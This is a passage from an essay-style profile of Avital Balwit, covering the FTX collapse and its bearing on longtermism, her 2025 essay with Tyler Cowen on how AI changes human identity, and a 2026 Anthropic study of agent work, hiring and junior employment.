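In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that the exchange couldn't pay them. It had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a year later a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

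The Future Fund's team resigned the day before the bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the team was devastated because the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit and two colleagues signed a statement saying they could no longer do their work or process grants, and condemning any deception or dishonesty by FTX's leaders.

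### Whether the fraud counts against longtermists

Balwit had cited longtermists' charitable giving and vegetarianism as evidence that they were unusually careful not to cause harm. Bankman-Fried was a vegan who gave large sums to charity. These traits are real signs of concern for others, but anyone relying on them would have had no warning about him.

In her favour, Bankman-Fried was one man in a movement of thousands, and people commit fraud for many reasons unrelated to the far future. Longtermist organisations had also published advice against doing harm for the sake of good ends. There is also little reason to blame the fund's staff for the fraud itself. A reader of the resignation post raised Kerry Vaughan's allegation that the movement had covered up earlier misconduct by Bankman-Fried. Vaughan replied that this was not a claim that the fund's team or the movement's leaders had known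 of any fraud while the fund was running.

The fraud also lost longtermism money and damaged its reputation, so Balwit could say, as she had about other harmful acts, that the theory never recommended it. But this is easier to say now that Bankman-Fried has failed. Beforehand, someone who expected to get away with the fraud and give the profits to good causes could have concluded that the theory did recommend it.

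The fraud is weak evidence of how the typical longtermist behaves, so it doesn't refute Balwit's claim if she meant it to be about typical members. But it does count against using the claim as reassurance, because the harm a movement does depends heavily on its few richest and most powerful members, who may be quite unlike the rest. Sempere (2022) put the money available to effective altruism at its peak at close to $50 billion, and cited a mid-2022 Forbes estimate that Bankman-Fried, who committed the fraud, had $24 billion, which would be nearly half of the total.

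Cremer's proposals dealt with this problem, and adopting them didn't require anyone to suspect Bankman-Fried. A wider range of donors wouldn't have prevented the fraud, but fewer grantees would have lost their funding at once. Protection for whistle-blowers might have brought concerns about him into the open sooner. After the collapse MacAskill said he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. Cremer, writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, was annoyed that people said so only after FTX failed.

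### What was left of the $20 billion

The $20 billion that Balwit had cited as committed to longtermist ideas was part of a larger sum committed to effective altruism as a whole, which Benjamin Todd estimated at around $46 billion in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). Todd gave the creation of FTX as one reason the total had grown so much.

Balwit didn't say how much of her $20 billion figure was FTX money, so the loss can only be estimated. If longtermist funds fell in the same proportion as Sempere's total, which lost $24 billion of $50 billion (48%), about $10 billion remained. The actual loss was probably larger, because Bankman-Fried's foundation gave so much to longtermist work and because falling share prices had also hurt other donors, some of whom later recovered part of their losses. However, much of the lost $24 billion was the estimated value of Bankman-Fried's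 companies and had never been available to spend.

At the 2021 spending rate of $200 million a year, $10 billion would still have lasted 50 years. By Balwit's test of neglectedness, each remaining dollar was worth more than when she wrote, because less money was available.

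## The 2025 essay with Tyler Cowen on AI and human identity

After the Future Fund closed, Balwit wrote mostly about AI. In *How We Can Regulate AI* (2023), she proposed keeping a registry of advanced chips, which are easier to track than software, and requiring developers to register large training runs in advance. Developers who broke safety standards would face penalties or have to stop training. Her 2025 essay with Tyler Cowen is about a problem that such rules would do little to address, which is what happens to people who take pride in their minds once machines think better than they do.

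Balwit wrote *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* with Tyler Cowen, whose blog prize had inspired the one she judged in 2022. The essay, about 4,000 words long, appeared in The Free Press on 12 May 2025. Balwit and Cowen each wrote some passages alone, and Cowen reprinted one of hers and one of his in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *How will AI change what it means to be human?* He noted there that her views "do not reflect those of her company".

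### Balwit's writing speed and Cowen's tenure

Balwit and Cowen ask what it means to be human alongside superintelligent machines, what is special about our minds, and what is "left for our species to do" (quoted in Rainie, 2025, *The mixed impact AI systems will have*). A superintelligent machine would outdo people at almost all mental work. These questions are most pressing for someone who expects such machines soon.

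In her own passage, Balwit explains why she finds the essay's questions pressing. She used to pride herself on writing good memos, strategy documents and talking points at 2,000 words an hour. By May 2025 she called that skill obsolete, although she still thought she wrote better than AI models. She expected their writing to match hers soon and then surpass it.

A skill can become obsolete while a person is still better at it than the machine. Suppose Balwit takes an hour to write a 2,000-word memo, while a model drafts one in a minute and she needs 19 minutes to bring it up to her standard. She can now finish three memos in an hour, but so can anyone who edits as well as she does, including people who could never have written as fast. Her writing speed no longer matters much, though her judgement of a draft still matters until the models write better than she does and her corrections stop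 helping.

Balwit wrote that she was impressed by Claude and humbled by how easily it does "what used to make me feel uniquely ...". She sometimes takes the model a hard question that she might have asked someone she loves, and finds this eerie. Close relationships are an obvious place to look for worth when work no longer provides it, but if part of being close to someone is that they come to you for advice, AI can compete there too.

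Cowen was in a safer position. At 63, with tenure at a state university, he didn't worry about his own future, but he asked himself every day how to stay relevant. He called dismissing AI because it makes things up "the fool's trap of 2025". What models will do in five years matters more than their present mistakes to someone choosing a career or what to study, though anyone relying on a model today still has to check its facts.

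Balwit gave more practical advice in another 2025 essay, *Career Advice from the AI Frontier*. She suggested that people base their self-worth on qualities such as kindness, courage, persistence and humour, and put more effort into choosing goals and judging results. She also warned that retraining once may not be enough. The advice about goals and results may not last long, because these are also mental skills, and by her own forecast machines will probably overtake people at them. The advice about self-worth should last longer, but only if people stop comparing themselves, because needing to be the funniest person in the room is as risky as needing to be the fastest writer.

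### Rank and the value of using a skill

Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, but millions of people still play because they enjoy it and like getting better at it, which they can do however strong the machines are. Balwit seems to agree. She wrote in *Career Advice from the AI Frontier* that she writes some pieces without AI because struggling with ideas develops her thinking, even if the result is no better. Her 2024 Palladium essay described an AI researcher who took up jiu-jitsu and surfing without needing to excel at them.

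This works less well for memos, because an employer wants the memo itself. If Claude can write an equally good one in a minute, nobody will pay her to spend an hour on it, even if she enjoys writing it.

Her phrase "uniquely valuable" also combines being better than others with being needed, and people can lose one without the other. In an office of 20 people, only one is the fastest writer, and the other 19 have presumably found other reasons to think well of themselves. If AI took away only first place, the crisis would fall mainly on a small number of high achievers. But the 19 slower writers were still good enough for someone to depend on them and pay them, and a hobby would replace neither the wage nor the feeling that others rely on them. For most people, no longer being needed is probably the greater loss. Balwit thought that if AI eliminated large numbers of jobs, people should receive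 transfers that preserved their dignity and economic security. Transfers could replace the wage, but it is much less certain that they would preserve dignity.

A year after the essay with Cowen, Balwit looked for worth outside skill. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* she wrote that intense, world-shaping work is one of the oldest ways to find meaning, but that the people around her, for all their reasoning, had no answer to what makes a life well lived. Religion attracted her partly because it reminds people to be humble. Building AI takes some confidence in one's own judgement, but overconfidence "could be, quite literally, catastrophic", and she thought secular culture gave fewer such reminders.

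She also adopted the Christian essayist G. K. Chesterton's argument that the goodness of religion is evidence, though not proof, that it is true. This is weak evidence, since a comforting falsehood might do the same good. But a religious answer has a clear advantage over the career advice, because if people have worth regardless of what they can do, a machine can't take it away by doing more. Balwit, who is agnostic, was still looking for a reason to believe that people have this kind of worth.

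### The livestream and the replies

Bari Weiss, who founded and edits The Free Press, interviewed Cowen and Balwit in a livestream on 13 May 2025. In *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*, Weiss (2025) called their essay the most important on AI that the publication had run and said it was about "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced". The 45-minute recording is for paying subscribers. According to the summary in The Free Press's *How to Prepare for the AI Takeover*, the three discussed whether we are helping to make ourselves obsolete, what that would mean for human flourishing, and how to adapt.

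Rainie, who directs the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, responded three days later. He compared the essay with the centre's 286-page report *Being Human in 2035*, in which scores of experts disagreed about whether AI would change people for better or worse. Alexa Raad, a technology executive, expected creativity, empathy, critical thinking and close relationships to survive. The sociologist Marcus van der Erve thought AI might bring either abundance or obsolescence.

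These answers are only loosely comparable with the essay. The question, printed in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part I Continued*, was about the daily lives of "digitally connected people" in 2035 and about AI in general. Respondents could have been expecting anything from slightly better chatbots to superintelligence, so their mixed answers are little evidence of what would happen if AI becomes as capable as Balwit expects.

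Rainie also cited research by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford that bears more directly on identity. They found that people who read about advances in AI were more likely to treat distinctively human attributes, such as humour, morality and love, as essential to human nature. This suggests that people may protect their idea of humanity by basing it less on abilities that machines have recently gained. It doesn't show that doing so comforts them, since a person can believe that love is the essence of being human and still feel useless at work.

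Other writers took up the question without mentioning Balwit. In *Not Letting AI Master Us*, MacLean (2025) criticised Cowen for cheerfully reporting that he spent his "liberated time and energy" reading Trollope. That remark seems to come from a different column, so MacLean was replying to Cowen's optimism in general rather than to the joint essay. MacLean also thought language models might be approaching a limit, but their progress since then has proved him wrong.

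His main argument doesn't depend on that prediction. He thinks that writing is a way of thinking, and that a student who has a machine write an essay is like an athlete who sends a robot to lift weights. If he is right, people who stop writing lose much more than their rank. This also complicates the memo example, because people often discover while writing a strategy document that the strategy doesn't work. A model might notice the flaw too, but the writer wouldn't get the practice of finding it. Balwit writes some pieces unaided for a similar reason. She learned to write before the models arrived, however, and a student who never learns doesn't have that choice.

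Thrive Global's *AI Is Dethroning Human Intelligence* (2025) welcomed AI overtaking human intelligence as a chance to stop overvaluing the intellect. An article in Compact argued instead that AI which competes with human writers and artists will make people less free and less virtuous, and called for limits on its spread and an end to the pursuit of superintelligence. Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can stop the change. In 2021 Balwit had argued that longtermists couldn't halt technology on their own, and advice on adapting makes most sense to someone who still believes that. Readers who think governments could halt it may ask why they should adapt to something her employer is choosing to build.

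### Anthropic's workforce in 2026

Seventeen months after the essay, economists at Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI had changed work at the company. It found that by August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only agents that employees were directing. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

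Agent hours measure work poorly, since a slow agent logs more of them than a quick one for the same result. Output figures are more useful. Engineers each submitted 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. The economists also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters' output rose a lot, and engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people.

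The economists acknowledged that engineers didn't adopt agents at random. They followed the same people over time, which rules out the possibility that adopters had always been more productive. But an engineer might start using agents when a large project begins, and would then have written more code anyway.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relayed a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as November, and a company that sells AI agents benefits from showing that they do a lot of work. These incentives are a good reason to want outsiders to repeat the study, but they don't identify an error in it.

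According to the study, the work left for people in 2026 is a great deal of supervision. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The share of work that goes into managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise. The memo example would lead one to expect this while people still judge drafts better than models do. It may not last, because a company whose agents are delayed waiting for human attention has a strong reason to make them need less of it.

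The study measured work, not self-worth. Anthropic (2025) came closer to measuring self-worth in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 long interviews, and found both hope and concern. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* quoted the remark "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job" and reported worries about fading skills. These responses resemble Balwit's mixture of admiration and unease, but they come from people at the same company and fall far short of showing a crisis for humanity. Her forecast about prose is also unsettled, since counts of hours and code don't show whether a model now writes better than she does.

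The clearest losses so far have been among people at the start of their careers. Between early 2025 and 2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. The company tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors would have doubled, while the number of more senior staff would have more than tripled. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

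The pattern elsewhere looks similar but milder. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on economists' interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. Earlier that year, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. These findings all come from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

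These results fit what Cowen wrote about his own security better than what Balwit wrote about her obsolescence. Established workers have mostly kept their jobs, and at Anthropic their judgement has become more valuable. Balwit described losing a skill she had already built a career on, whereas a graduate who isn't hired may never acquire one. People usually develop judgement by doing junior work, so companies that cut that work may later run short of the judgement they now want most. One contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III* made the related point that children are told at school their future jobs don't exist yet, so neither parents nor teachers can prepare them well.
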